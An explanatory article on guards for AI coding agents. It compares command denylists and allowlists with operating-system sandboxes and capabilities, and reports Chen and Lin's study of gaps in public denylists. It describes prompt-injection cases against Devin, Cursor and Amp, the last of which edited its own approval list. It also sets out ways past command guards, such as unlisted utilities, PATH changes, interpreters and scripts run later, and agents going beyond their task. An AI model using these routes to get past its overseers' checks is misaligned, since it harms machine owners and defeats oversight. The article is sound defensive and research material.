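# Guards for AI agents: forbidding commands compared with removing capabilities

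## What a guard does and what it guards against

An AI agent is a language model together with software that carries out the actions the model proposes. A plain chatbot only returns text, but an agent can also edit files, run commands, query a database or send requests over the internet, usually with the permissions of the person who started it. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write and repair code.

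A wrong action on a real machine can destroy data or reveal a secret, so people who run agents put guards around them. A guard is any mechanism outside the model that can stop an action before it takes effect. Some guards block a list of forbidden actions and allow everything else. Others withhold the permission a harmful action needs, so the action fails however the model words the request. The machine's owner cares about effects, such as the loss of a file or the disclosure of a password, but the model produces text, and many different texts can cause the same effect. Much of the difficulty of building a guard comes from this mismatch.

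Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a project folder. The machine has internet access and holds the password to a production database, the live one with real customers' data. The password must not leave the machine, production data must not be deleted, and files outside the project must not change. The task doesn't obviously require the password or the live database, but the agent can reach both.

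### The path of an action

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex runs. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model responds with either a closing message or a request for a tool call. A tool call is structured data. In Bolin's example, it names the tool `shell` and specifies the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file, and the folder to run it in. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

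A model's tool call changes nothing on the machine until the harness acts on it. Suppose the call is `npm test`, which runs the tests of a JavaScript project. The harness reads the call and starts a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell starts `npm`, `npm` starts whatever test program the project's files name, and that program may start others. Each of these programs must make a request to the operating system to open a file or make a network connection. If the connection leads to a database on another machine, the database server separately decides whether to allow the program's request.

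A guard can stand at any of these points:

1. **The tool list.** The harness can leave a tool out of what the model sees. In Claude Code, according to the documentation from Anthropic, a deny rule that consists of a tool's bare name removes the tool altogether. A narrower rule such as `Bash(rm *)`, which covers shell commands that begin with the deletion command `rm`, leaves the shell available and blocks only the calls that match.
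2. **The harness, between proposal and execution.** Here the harness can compare the call with a set of rules, ask a person, or run a checking program that the owner has supplied (a "hook").
3. **The tool itself.** A tool with one narrow job can check its own arguments before it acts.
4. **The operating system.** A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system, or a virtual machine, limits what a program and its child processes can reach. In Claude Code the user names the files and network domains that shell commands may touch, and, as Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains, the operating system holds every command and its children to that boundary.
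5. **The far end.** A database server can refuse a deletion if the account that requests it has no right to delete.

Not every action passes through all of these points. The Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. It does not cover tools that a user attaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting outside tools to agents. Bolin notes that those tools have to enforce their own limits. Similarly, Claude Code's sandbox governs shell commands, while permission rules in the harness govern the built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages. A sandbox entry that forbids reading a folder therefore does not stop the built-in reading tool, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. To cover everything with one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container or virtual machine. A guide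 from the University of Vermont also warns that the built-in tools and the shell are two routes to the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

For the password in the example to leak, some process has to read it and some process has to send it out. A guard could stop the leak at either step. Anthropic argues for limiting both file and network access, because an agent under an attacker's influence could send out sensitive files if only file access were limited, and could escape the sandbox and regain network access if only the network were limited.

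### Why the model's own judgement is not a guard

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a programmer can write "never touch the production database" into an agent's instructions. Both make damage less likely, but neither is a guard in the sense used here. The Claude Code documentation makes the same distinction between instructions, which shape what the model tries to do, and permission rules, which the harness enforces regardless of the prompt.

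The model may make a mistake without having bad intent or being deceived. On the test-repair task, it might mistake the production database's settings file for the test database's, then run a cleanup step that empties every table. Agents need limits "that hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing", according to a UT Austin lecture on agent permissions. An instruction to be careful cannot be such a limit, because the agent in this case already believes it is being careful.

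The model may also reach its goal in a way nobody intended. If the test fails because of a fault in a shared library, the shortest repair may be to edit the library, which sits outside the project folder and which other projects use. The test then passes and the agent has fulfilled the request, but the programmer finds out about the third forbidden effect days later, when something else breaks.

Another threat is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads and the model follows them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) collects eleven attacks on real agents, several of them close to the example. In one, an attacker placed instructions on the kind of page programmers use to discuss code. When a user told the coding agent Devin to work with that page, Devin used its own shell and browser tools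 to send secrets from its environment to the attacker's server. In another, a ticket in the task-tracking system Jira led the code editor Cursor to leak secrets from a code repository and login details for Amazon's cloud service. Simple changes of wording got past the model's built-in precautions. That attack required a developer to have switched off human approval, so it is evidence of what the model does when no other check remains, which is the relevant case here.

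Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that better training can completely remove the problem, partly because the behaviour behind prompt injection is also useful. An agent asked to summarise an issue on a code-hosting site may find that it depends on a second issue, and a good agent will read that one too, changing its course because of text it came across. Agents also have to read tool documentation and do what it describes. Helpful text differs from an attack in its source and in how far it moves the task, and current agents have no dependable record of the source.

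The more general objection is that a model's behaviour is probabilistic, so it cannot be relied on to deny access every time. Suppose, for illustration, that a model correctly denies access 99% of the time. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts then has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and this can favour the attacker, who may search methodically for inputs that look harmless but cause a violation. Engineers can prove that some conventional mechanisms will enforce a policy in every case, but no one can currently prove this for a language model.

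The same objection applies to some guards. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews proposed actions in place of the user. The classifier is a guard because it is outside the agent's model and can stop an action, and it may be useful. But its errors are also statistical, so a policy that has to hold whatever action the model proposes cannot depend on it alone.

### Lists, rights and defaults

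A **denylist** is a list of actions to refuse, and the guard refuses only those. An **allowlist** is a list of actions to permit; the guard refuses anything else or sends it to a person for approval. **Default deny** is the rule that nothing is permitted unless someone has granted it. An allowlist is one form of default deny when being on the list is the only way for an action to be permitted.

Products mix the two kinds of list. Claude Code checks its deny rules first, then the rules that require asking the user, then the allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. An administrator therefore cannot forbid a family of commands and allow a harmless exception. For example, a rule denying every command that begins with `aws`, the command-line program for Amazon's cloud, overrides a rule allowing `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files.

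Lists of this sort do not limit the rights a program has once it runs. On most computers, those rights come from the user's account. To open a file, a program supplies the file's name, and the operating system checks whether the account may open it. Security researchers use the term **ambient authority** for rights that a program has only because of the account it runs under and can use just by naming an object. The test runner in the example does not need the production password, but it can open the password file because the programmer's account can, and so can every other program that the agent starts under that account.

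A **capability** is a program's right to perform certain operations on a certain object. (In AI research the word usually means what a model is able to do; the security term is older and unrelated.) *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines it as "an unforgeable ticket" that, when presented, proves the holder may have access to the object named on it. An open file on an ordinary computer is close to a capability. When a program opens a file for reading, the operating system adds an entry to a table that the program cannot alter, and gives the program a number that points to the entry. The program can use that number only to read that file. On a system that worked by capabilities alone, a program without an entry for the password file could not get one by giving the file's name.

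### What a guard has to satisfy

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write and run their own programs on it. Earlier defences had concentrated on keeping outsiders out. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported the work of a panel of specialists, took the main threat to be a malicious user who already had legitimate access. An agent with a shell is in much the same position, whether or not anyone means harm, because it already has access and can write any program.

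The panel's answer was the reference monitor, the idea of checking every reference a program makes to another program, data or device against a record of authorised references. The record can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. In the example, the test runner's row would have "read, write" under the project folder and a blank under the password file. Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism, and agents easily break all of them.

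The guard must always be invoked. Anderson reasons that if the check is suspended for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other requirements too. The developer kit for building agents on Claude Code lets a developer supply a function that approves or refuses tool calls. Anthropic warns that in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the harness approves most calls before it reaches that function, so even a correct function never checks them.

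A guard must be tamper-proof. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, that tampered with the guard. Amp kept its list of automatically approved commands in a settings file that the agent could edit. Injected instructions told the agent to add malicious commands to the list, and it could then run them on the developer's machine without asking.

The guard must also be small enough that someone can analyze and test it and be sure the analysis and tests are complete. Test attacks are not a substitute. The panel observed that teams of friendly attackers could reveal flaws, but that a failed attack left the system's security unknown. Every such team the panel knew of had so far succeeded.

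Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference check. But programs had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the check switched off, so the check did not always apply. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have solved the problem, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and attackers in authorised exercises had already broken into it.

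Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial lists eight design principles, of which three bear most directly on agents.

*Fail-safe defaults* means basing access on permission rather than exclusion, which makes the designer's mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in what is permitted tends to block something legitimate, and the user complains at once. For example, if the programmer forgets to allow the test command, the repair stalls within a minute. When access is based on exclusion, a mistake tends to let something through, and nobody may notice in normal use. The programmer can forget to forbid one way of copying a file to the internet and not find out for months.

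*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object. This is much the same as Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked, but it adds that designers should be sceptical of saving effort by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A user who tells an agent "yes, and don't ask again" creates roughly this kind of remembered result. The files that the approved command runs can change later, even if the command itself doesn't.

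*Least privilege* means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of rights that the job needs. It limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. For agents it is also the hardest of the three to apply. The developer of a conventional phone app knows what the app is for and can request permissions to match, but an agent gets its job as a sentence from the user. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. Within the user's session, the agent needs only to reach that page and write in its comment box. If the next request is to summarise the issue, the agent should lose the right to write, but by then its context contains text from a page that anyone might have edited. Nobody has a general method for deriving the right set of permissions from such requests. The test-repair task is easier than most in this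 respect, because the project folder gives the owner an obvious boundary for the agent's permissions.

Saltzer and Schroeder regarded a violation of the principles as a sign of potential trouble that calls for careful review, not as the breach of an absolute rule. That seems the right approach for agents too.

### Two questions about any guard

The choice between a denylist and an allowlist determines only what happens to an action that is not on the list, though discussions of agent security often treat it as the whole choice. A separate choice is whether the guard inspects the text of a command or the object that the command touches when it runs. The two choices can combine in four ways.

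| | Inspects the text of a command | Inspects the object touched |
|---|---|---|
| **Permits what is not listed** | *Command denylist.* Refuse commands that begin with `rm`; run the rest. | *Protected paths, enforced by the operating system.* No process may open the folder that holds the password; other files stay open to all. |
| **Refuses what is not listed** | *Command allowlist.* Run `npm test`; refuse anything else or ask a person. | *Capability.* The agent's processes hold the right to read and write the project folder, and no other right. |

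Moving down the left-hand column adds some safety, but less than it seems to, because the guard still checks only the text of the command. `npm test` runs the project's test files, which the agent must be able to edit to do its job. The agent can write a test that opens the password file and sends the contents away, and the guard will still receive exactly the command it approved. Command denylists are also weak because the same program can be run by commands written in many different ways. The Claude Code documentation states that a rule on shell commands "isn't a security boundary around the program".

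Moving across the top row instead protects against rephrased commands. If the operating system blocks every process from opening the password folder, an agent can't get in by rewording its command. But the owner may still have left something off the list, such as a backup copy of the password in another folder.

The right column for a guard is not always obvious. Claude Code accepts rules that forbid reading a given path. The harness applies them to its own file tools and to commands it recognises, such as `cat`, by working out which file the command names. A Python script that opens the file itself gets past them, as does a search of the whole folder that never mentions the file. For shell commands, then, these rules inspect text, although they look like rules about objects. To inspect the object, a guard has to operate where the object is opened, which for files is in the operating system.

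The right place for a guard may be different for other kinds of agent. An agent that operates a web browser acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks is of little use because a click can do anything from turning a page to deleting an account. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that checks the messages passing between the browser and the website. A request to delete the account has to appear in those messages, whichever clicks the model chose.

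The bottom right-hand cell combines the safer answers to both questions, and it looks nearly sufficient to prevent the three forbidden effects in the example. A process that can access only the project folder cannot read a password stored elsewhere, connect to the database, or change anything outside the folder. It can still delete every file in the project, because the repair requires write access to the folder.

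## How lists of commands work and why they leave gaps

Agents that work in a terminal mostly rely on lists of commands. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes an arrangement that Claude Code, Codex and several similar products share. When the model proposes a command, the harness first checks a denylist and refuses the command if it matches any entry. Otherwise, the harness checks an allowlist and runs the command immediately if it matches an entry there. Any other command goes to a person for a decision, or in some newer products to a second model. Chen and Lin call these commands the ask-list, although usually nobody writes such a list down.

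Suppose that, in the test-repair example, the programmer has denied `rm *` and allowed `npm test`. The agent can run the tests any number of times. If it tries to delete an old build folder with `rm`, the harness blocks the command. If it tries to install a missing library, the harness prompts the programmer because neither list covers that command.

Products differ in how they settle conflicts between rules. Claude Code checks denials first. In Codex, each rule can allow, prompt or forbid, and when several rules match, the strictest decision applies, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. In OpenCode, an open-source agent, the last matching rule applies, so a broad permission at the bottom of the file cancels a denial higher up, according to OpenCode's *Permissions*. An organisation that wants a denial that later rules can't override has to write it as a "policy", a separate kind of entry that OpenCode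 applies after the ordinary rules and that can only deny.

The default rules also matter. OpenCode asks the user when no rule matches, but its default rules allow every action, except that it asks before the agent's reading tool opens an environment file, where programmers often keep passwords. Until the user adds rules, OpenCode therefore asks about almost nothing. Codex normally runs commands inside a sandbox, and its rules govern which ones may run outside it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a set-up in which common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, while rules block particular dangerous ones or send them to a person for review. An omission from a Codex list is therefore less dangerous, but only because the operating system enforces the sandbox.

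### How a rule matches a command

Chen and Lin define a deny rule as a function *r*(*c*, *a*) that takes a command *c* and its arguments *a* and returns true or false. A denylist blocks the command if any of its rules returns true. The definition does not include the command's effect on the machine, which is determined only when the command runs.

In Claude Code, a shell rule is a piece of text in which `*` stands for any run of characters, including spaces. A rule without a `*` matches one exact command. `Bash(cat *)` covers `cat notes.txt` but not `catdoc`, a different program that reads Word files. Without the space before the `*`, the rule would cover both. In `git log`, the word `log` determines what `git` will do. If an allow rule has the `*` before that word instead of after it, the rule also allows every other `git` command that ends the same way, including commands with options that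 make `git` start another program. Claude Code warns about such rules at startup.

Codex compares the words in a command with the words in a rule. A rule with the pattern `["git", "push"]` matches any command that begins with those two words, but it doesn't match if an option comes between them. A rule can include sample commands that should and should not match, and Codex checks these when it loads the rules file, which catches the mistakes that the rule's writer thought to test for. OpenCode compares wildcard patterns with the text of each command that its scanner finds in the line.

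The user has to answer a prompt when an allow rule fails to match a harmless command, but a harmful command may run if a deny rule fails to match it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults is based on this difference.

### Who decides about the rest

The ask-list is supposed to catch what the other two lists miss. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading the prompts.

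An experiment that Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers' own files were not at stake, and a programmer might be more careful with a real project, but that difference doesn't easily explain why the rate fell over the session. The fall is what one would expect from approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to a question that comes up too often.

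Chen and Lin conclude that the ask-list largely turns into a second allowlist, which leaves the denylist to do most of the blocking. Anthropic's figures on settings support this conclusion, since 62% of users have at some point either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan usually gives them more to judge than another shell command does after dozens of others that afternoon.

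Using a model to judge an agent's actions avoids the fatigue of human reviewers. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results of tool calls because they could contain injected instructions. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and anything it flags goes to a slower stage that reasons before deciding.

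The second stage reduces the number of harmless actions blocked but lets more unwanted ones through. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the true rate for the full process could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but had treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

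The classifier catches more dangerous commands than inattentive people do. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester experiment, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught 6 that the classifier missed, which leaves 110 that got past both. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, wrote synthetic attacks to find the classifier's weak points. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make auto mode the default, so independent tests would be welcome. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

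Codex has a similar arrangement. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions at the boundary of the sandbox. It doesn't review actions that stay inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that the reviewer's policy denies critical-risk actions outright and requires enough authorisation from the user for high-risk ones. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

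A judging model can evaluate what a command means, which a pattern cannot, and both companies' judges are probably better than a person clicking through prompts. But Chen and Lin point out that such a model still works from the text of the command, which it can misinterpret and which an attacker can write to mislead it. The model also doesn't stop a harmful command that an allow rule has already let through.

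### Where the gaps come from

Many programs can produce the same effect. A Unix machine has separate utilities to print a file, show its first or last lines, page through it, sort it, search it and number its lines. Each of them displays some or all of the file's contents, as do text editors. Chen and Lin examined a denylist from a public software project with six entries, all meant to stop the agent from displaying environment files. The entries named the best-known viewing and searching commands but left out utilities for copying and comparing files, which can also display a file's contents.

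Chen and Lin found support for two explanations of such omissions. One is that people who write denylists don't know the less popular commands, and the other is that they deliberately leave out commands with many uses because blocking them would disrupt ordinary work. Most of the real lists that Chen and Lin tested had these omissions. An attacker may not need to guess what is missing, because programmers often store the list in the same public repository as the code.

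The shell creates another gap by rewriting a command after the guard has checked it. Before the shell starts a program, it replaces variables with their values and wildcards with the names of matching files, runs any command nested inside the line and inserts its output, and strips quotation marks. If a user types `wc -l *.txt` in a folder with three text files, the line-counting program `wc` receives three file names and no asterisk. A guard that compares the typed text with a list may therefore check different text from what the program receives. Many programs also treat a word that begins with a hyphen as an option, so a wildcard that matches a file with such a name can switch on that option. For this reason, Claude Code asks the user about bare wildcards in commands such as `find` and `sort`.

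Some permitted programs can run other code. A rule that allows the `python` interpreter with any arguments allows everything a Python program can do, including starting other programs. Less obviously, the search utility `find` can delete the files it finds, and tools that run a command inside a container or a prepared environment accept any command.

Anthropic has tried to list the programs with this property. When a user turns on auto mode, Claude Code sets aside the user's allow rules for shells, interpreters and package managers' script runners, so that the classifier reviews those commands. Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Chen and Lin worked out the list's contents by experiment and found that it omitted a standard text-processing utility that is present on every Unix-like system, has its own small programming language and can start a shell. They reported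 the omission to Anthropic. An agent's users will probably miss more of these programs than the engineers who built it.

The forbidden step may instead be in a file that an innocent-looking command runs later, like the test file that `npm test` runs in the earlier example. Build scripts, package install scripts and Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically at set moments, such as just before it records a change) work in the same way. An agent can write the file in one action and run it in another, without a forbidden command appearing in either. Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command that changes folder and then starts Git, because the new folder may have its own hooks.

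Models that judge commands reduce this gap but do not close it. In auto mode, edits to files inside the project skip the classifier because the user can review them through version control, but the agent may run an edited file before anyone has reviewed it. Anthropic instructs the classifier to evaluate any code that the agent wrote earlier and now tries to run, which it can do because the code appears in the record of tool calls. The classifier does not see the code in a script that was already in the project, because it never receives the contents of files that the agent has read.

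An agent can also get the same result with a different tool. OpenCode's base rules require approval before the reading tool opens an environment file, but they allow shell commands, so the agent can display the same file from the shell without approval. Claude Code has the same problem with network access. A rule can restrict the page-fetching tool to one website, but Anthropic notes that an agent with a shell can still reach any address with programs such as `curl`.

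Even a complete list of commands would become outdated, because operating systems gain new commands, updates add options to old programs, and an agent that repairs software often installs packages itself. The guard's own checks also change between versions. Claude Code began checking where a command's redirected input comes from in version 2.1.257, and which files the utility `tee` writes to in version 2.1.269, so the same rules could provide weaker protection in an older version.

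Security companies have found problems like these in many products. Adversa AI reported in June 2026 that ten of the eleven open-source agents it surveyed were affected. The code editor Cursor retired its denylist. Novee, another security company, reported finding a new way past the guard after each patch. These reports deserve some caution because security companies have a commercial reason to publicise failures. However, they are consistent with Chen and Lin's academic findings.

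### Why an allowlist of names shares the fault

In his 2005 essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, the security specialist Marcus Ranum criticised the practice of listing forbidden things, which he called "enumerating badness". Antivirus packages of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer. He argued that it would be much simpler to list those 30 and block everything else.

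Ranum's allowlist solves about half the problem for agents. Nobody has to think of every harmful command, and a newly installed program gets no permission until someone grants it. But the allowlist works only if each program on it does its usual job. An agent chooses the program's arguments and often writes the files the program reads, so the program's name doesn't determine what it will do.

The same command name can run different programs. When a command gives only a name, the shell searches the folders listed in a variable called `PATH`, in order, and runs the first program it finds with that name. If an agent changes `PATH`, or puts its own file in an earlier folder, the same command can run different code. Other variables change how a program behaves once it has started. A flaw in Cursor's allowlist, CVE-2026-22708, let an agent change such variables without approval and so alter what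 approved commands did.

An allowlist author can also try to restrict the arguments, but Anthropic calls such patterns fragile. A rule meant to allow downloads from one website will fail to match a legitimate download if an option comes before the address or if the address is in a variable. These failures are only a nuisance. The more serious problem is that the rule does not limit the rest of the command. If it has a `*` after the address, it allows any further options, and some of those may write files or contact a second site.

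In practice, people write much looser rules than this. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for the shell by hand by June 2026. It reports that 43% had a rule allowing an interpreter such as Python or Node and another 5% allowed any command, which it considers essentially equivalent. People who repeatedly have to approve Python scripts will understandably write a rule to stop the prompts, but the allowlist then permits almost anything the agent can express in Python.

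An entry on an allowlist is safe if every run of the program stays within the policy, whatever arguments, files and variables the agent can supply. A program that only prints the name of the current folder meets this condition, as long as the command name runs the genuine program. Test runners, build tools and package managers don't meet it, and a coding agent can do little without them.

### Parsing commands as the shell does

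A defender of lists could reply that crude matching causes much of this, and that a guard should parse commands as the shell does. The major products already do this to some extent.

Claude Code splits a line wherever the shell would start a new command. The line runs without a prompt only if every part is permitted, and a single part that matches a deny rule blocks the whole line, even if that part is nested inside another command. Claude Code also ignores certain wrappers when matching rules, such as `timeout`, which runs another program for a limited period. If a command begins by setting a variable, a deny rule still matches, but an allow rule matches only if the variable is on a short list of safe ones. This is sensible because an unknown variable might change what the program does. Claude Code prompts the user when it can't fully parse a command, rather than treating the command as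 read-only, and it always prompts for commands longer than 10,000 characters.

Codex splits a script into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by simple operators. If the script contains variables, wildcards, redirections or loops, Codex treats all of it as one command to the shell. A rule that allows one of the programs inside then doesn't match, which is the cautious result. But a rule that forbids one of them doesn't match either, so safety depends on what Codex does with a command that no rule covers. OpenCode returns an error when its scanner can't safely analyse a command.

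Parsing of this kind can close the gap left by the shell's rewriting, as long as the guard refuses or sends for approval anything it can't resolve. Some commands can't be resolved in advance because the rewriting depends on what happens after the check. If a line runs one command and uses its output in the next, no parser can determine the final text until the first command has run. The contents of a folder may change between the check and the moment the shell expands a wildcard. The guard also has to follow the rules of the right shell, since PowerShell on Windows parses a line differently from Bash on Linux.

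A strict parser blocks or flags a lot of legitimate work because ordinary scripts are full of variables and redirections. Sending the difficult cases to a person adds to the prompts that people have already stopped reading. If the agent were limited to a simple subset of shell commands, the parser would rarely encounter one it couldn't analyze, and a current model could probably do most tasks within that subset.

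Even a perfect parser can only establish which program the shell will start and with which arguments. For example, it can determine that `npm test` will start the test runner, but not what the test files will do.

### What no checker can decide

The next step would be to analyse those files too, before the guard lets anything run them. Programs that look for dangerous behaviour in other programs are common and useful, but Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what they can do. The theorem covers properties of what a program does, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

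No checker can always tell whether a program would read the password file. To see why, suppose one could. Take any program P and write a new program Q that first simulates P, without letting it touch any real file, and then reads the password file. Q reads the file if P finishes, and never gets that far if P runs for ever. Running the checker on Q would therefore show whether P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

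The proof assumes a machine with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, and a checker could in principle work through all of them, but there are far too many for this to help. The theorem allows for checkers that succeed on a great many programs, but any checker that always gives an answer must sometimes refuse a harmless program or admit a harmful one. This applies to a judging model too, however good it becomes.

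A guard's designer can still choose whether it errs by refusing harmless programs or by allowing harmful ones. A checker that refuses every program it cannot prove harmless will never allow a harmful one. This may be practical for simple programs in restricted languages, but it would constantly obstruct the test-repair task. Test code commonly opens files whose names it works out while running, and the checker would have to refuse it unless it could show that none of those names could be the password file's. Allowing programs that the checker cannot classify keeps the agent useful, but both agents and attackers can write harmful programs of this kind.

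These limits apply to guards that try to predict what a program will do. A guard in the operating system avoids them because it can let the program run and refuse any request for the password file.

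## How incomplete real lists of forbidden commands are

Chen and Lin measured how often denylists in public software projects have gaps. They concentrated on gaps where an unlisted program causes the effect that the list was meant to prevent. Their tool, ShellSieve, uses a language model to suggest such programs, then runs each one to check that it works. They applied it to 1,709 lists from GitHub and seven kinds of file operation. For every kind of operation, most of the lists that blocked some commands for it left at least one other open.

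### What counts as a gap

A denylist names commands, but the study had to compare lists by the effects they prevent. Chen and Lin define an operation as one change to a particular file or folder, or one disclosure of its contents. The seven kinds are reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, changing its permissions, and changing its owner or group. Moving a file counts as a copy followed by a deletion. Running code is not a separate kind because it leaves no single trace of its own on the disk. The study counts a rule that forbids a program that runs code under the operations that code could perform on files.

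A list blocks an operation if it forbids at least one command that would perform it. Suppose the programmer in the test-repair example writes two rules, one against `rm *` and one against `cat *.env`, which prints environment files. The list then blocks deleting files and reading environment files. It doesn't block reading `README.md`, because no rule forbids any command that prints that file. Chen and Lin leave such operations out of their count, reasoning that the list's author probably didn't want to prevent them.

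The list *fully* blocks an operation *o* if it refuses every command on the machine that can perform it:

for every command *c* and all arguments *a*, if *c* with *a* performs *o*, the list refuses *c* with *a*.

The list *incompletely* blocks *o* if it refuses at least one command that performs *o* but this condition fails:

for some command *c* and some arguments *a*, *c* with *a* performs *o* and the list does not refuse it.

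Chen and Lin call a command that gets through in this way a bypass. A bypass only has to have the same effect on the file as the blocked command, and it can be one that is normally used for something quite different. It doesn't require a flaw in the agent or the operating system. Most bypasses in the study are ordinary programs that come with the machine.

### How ShellSieve finds gaps

Information about what each program can do is scattered through manuals written in many different styles, so Chen and Lin use a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to extract it. For each program in the machine's standard folders and each command named in the lists, ShellSieve gives the model the help text, the manual pages and any entry in GTFOBins, a public catalogue of standard programs that intruders can misuse. The model proposes operations that the command might perform and the arguments needed for them.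 Each proposal must work without chaining other commands.

For commands that come from a denylist, ShellSieve also requires that the list block the command with the proposed arguments. If a rule blocks `cat` only for environment files, we can't infer what its author wanted to prevent from the fact that `cat` can print other files.

ShellSieve then runs each proposal in a sandbox on newly created files. To test for reading, it puts a unique token in a file and checks whether the token appears in the command's output. To test for writing, it gives the command a token and checks whether the token ends up in an existing file. A deletion counts if the file is gone afterwards. For permissions, ShellSieve sets the file's initial permissions and requires a specific different setting at the end, so a command that does nothing can't pass. The tests ignore warnings and error codes, since a command that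 prints a file along with an error message has still disclosed the file's contents.

Chen and Lin ran the proposed commands rather than asking a second model to judge them, because a second model could make the same mistakes as the first, such as inventing an option or using one from an old version. When a proposal fails, ShellSieve returns the error output to the model, which can try again up to five times. This lets the model correct small faults, such as a missing quotation mark.

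Finally, ShellSieve compares the operations each list blocks with the operations each unlisted command performs, and any overlap is a bypass. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, so an attacker could easily afford to search one project's list in the same way.

### The lists and the test machine

Chen and Lin found 24,453 repositories on GitHub with denylists for Claude Code, 1,253 with lists for OpenCode and 142 with lists for Codex, whose command rules were new and marked as experimental. To save time, they randomly sampled 1,000 of the Claude Code repositories. The final 1,709 lists contain 13,332 rules, or about eight per list. The projects use 152 programming languages. Most have only a handful of stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, but a few have more than 1,000. More lists block deletion than any other operation.

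Claude Code accounts for about 95% of the repositories the search found but a much smaller share of the sample. The pooled results are therefore not an estimate for all public lists, although the results for each agent suggest that the weighting makes little difference.

The test machine was a Debian 13.5 container image with the standard GNU utilities, which Chen and Lin regard as typical of a developer's Linux laptop. The number of bypasses depends on the installed software. A laptop with more software has more commands for a list's author to think of, and a Mac or Windows machine has different commands.

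### How many lists have gaps

For each of the seven operations, Chen and Lin calculated what share of the lists that block it at least partly still leave a way to perform it. The share ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%.

Each percentage is a share of the lists that block a particular operation, so the range doesn't show what share of all lists have a gap somewhere. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, repeats the range but wrongly attributes it to different classes of bypass, when it comes from different file operations.

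Lists from better-known projects did a little better, as projects with at least 1,000 stars had the lowest rate of incomplete blocking for four of the seven operations. But no group did well on any operation, with rates above 44% at every level of popularity and above 46% for every agent. The lowest of these figures may be partly due to chance, because few projects have at least 1,000 stars and few lists were written for Codex.

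### How long a complete list would be

Chen and Lin also counted the commands that an author would have to add to each incomplete list to block an operation fully.

| Operation | Fewest to add | Average | Most to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
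| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

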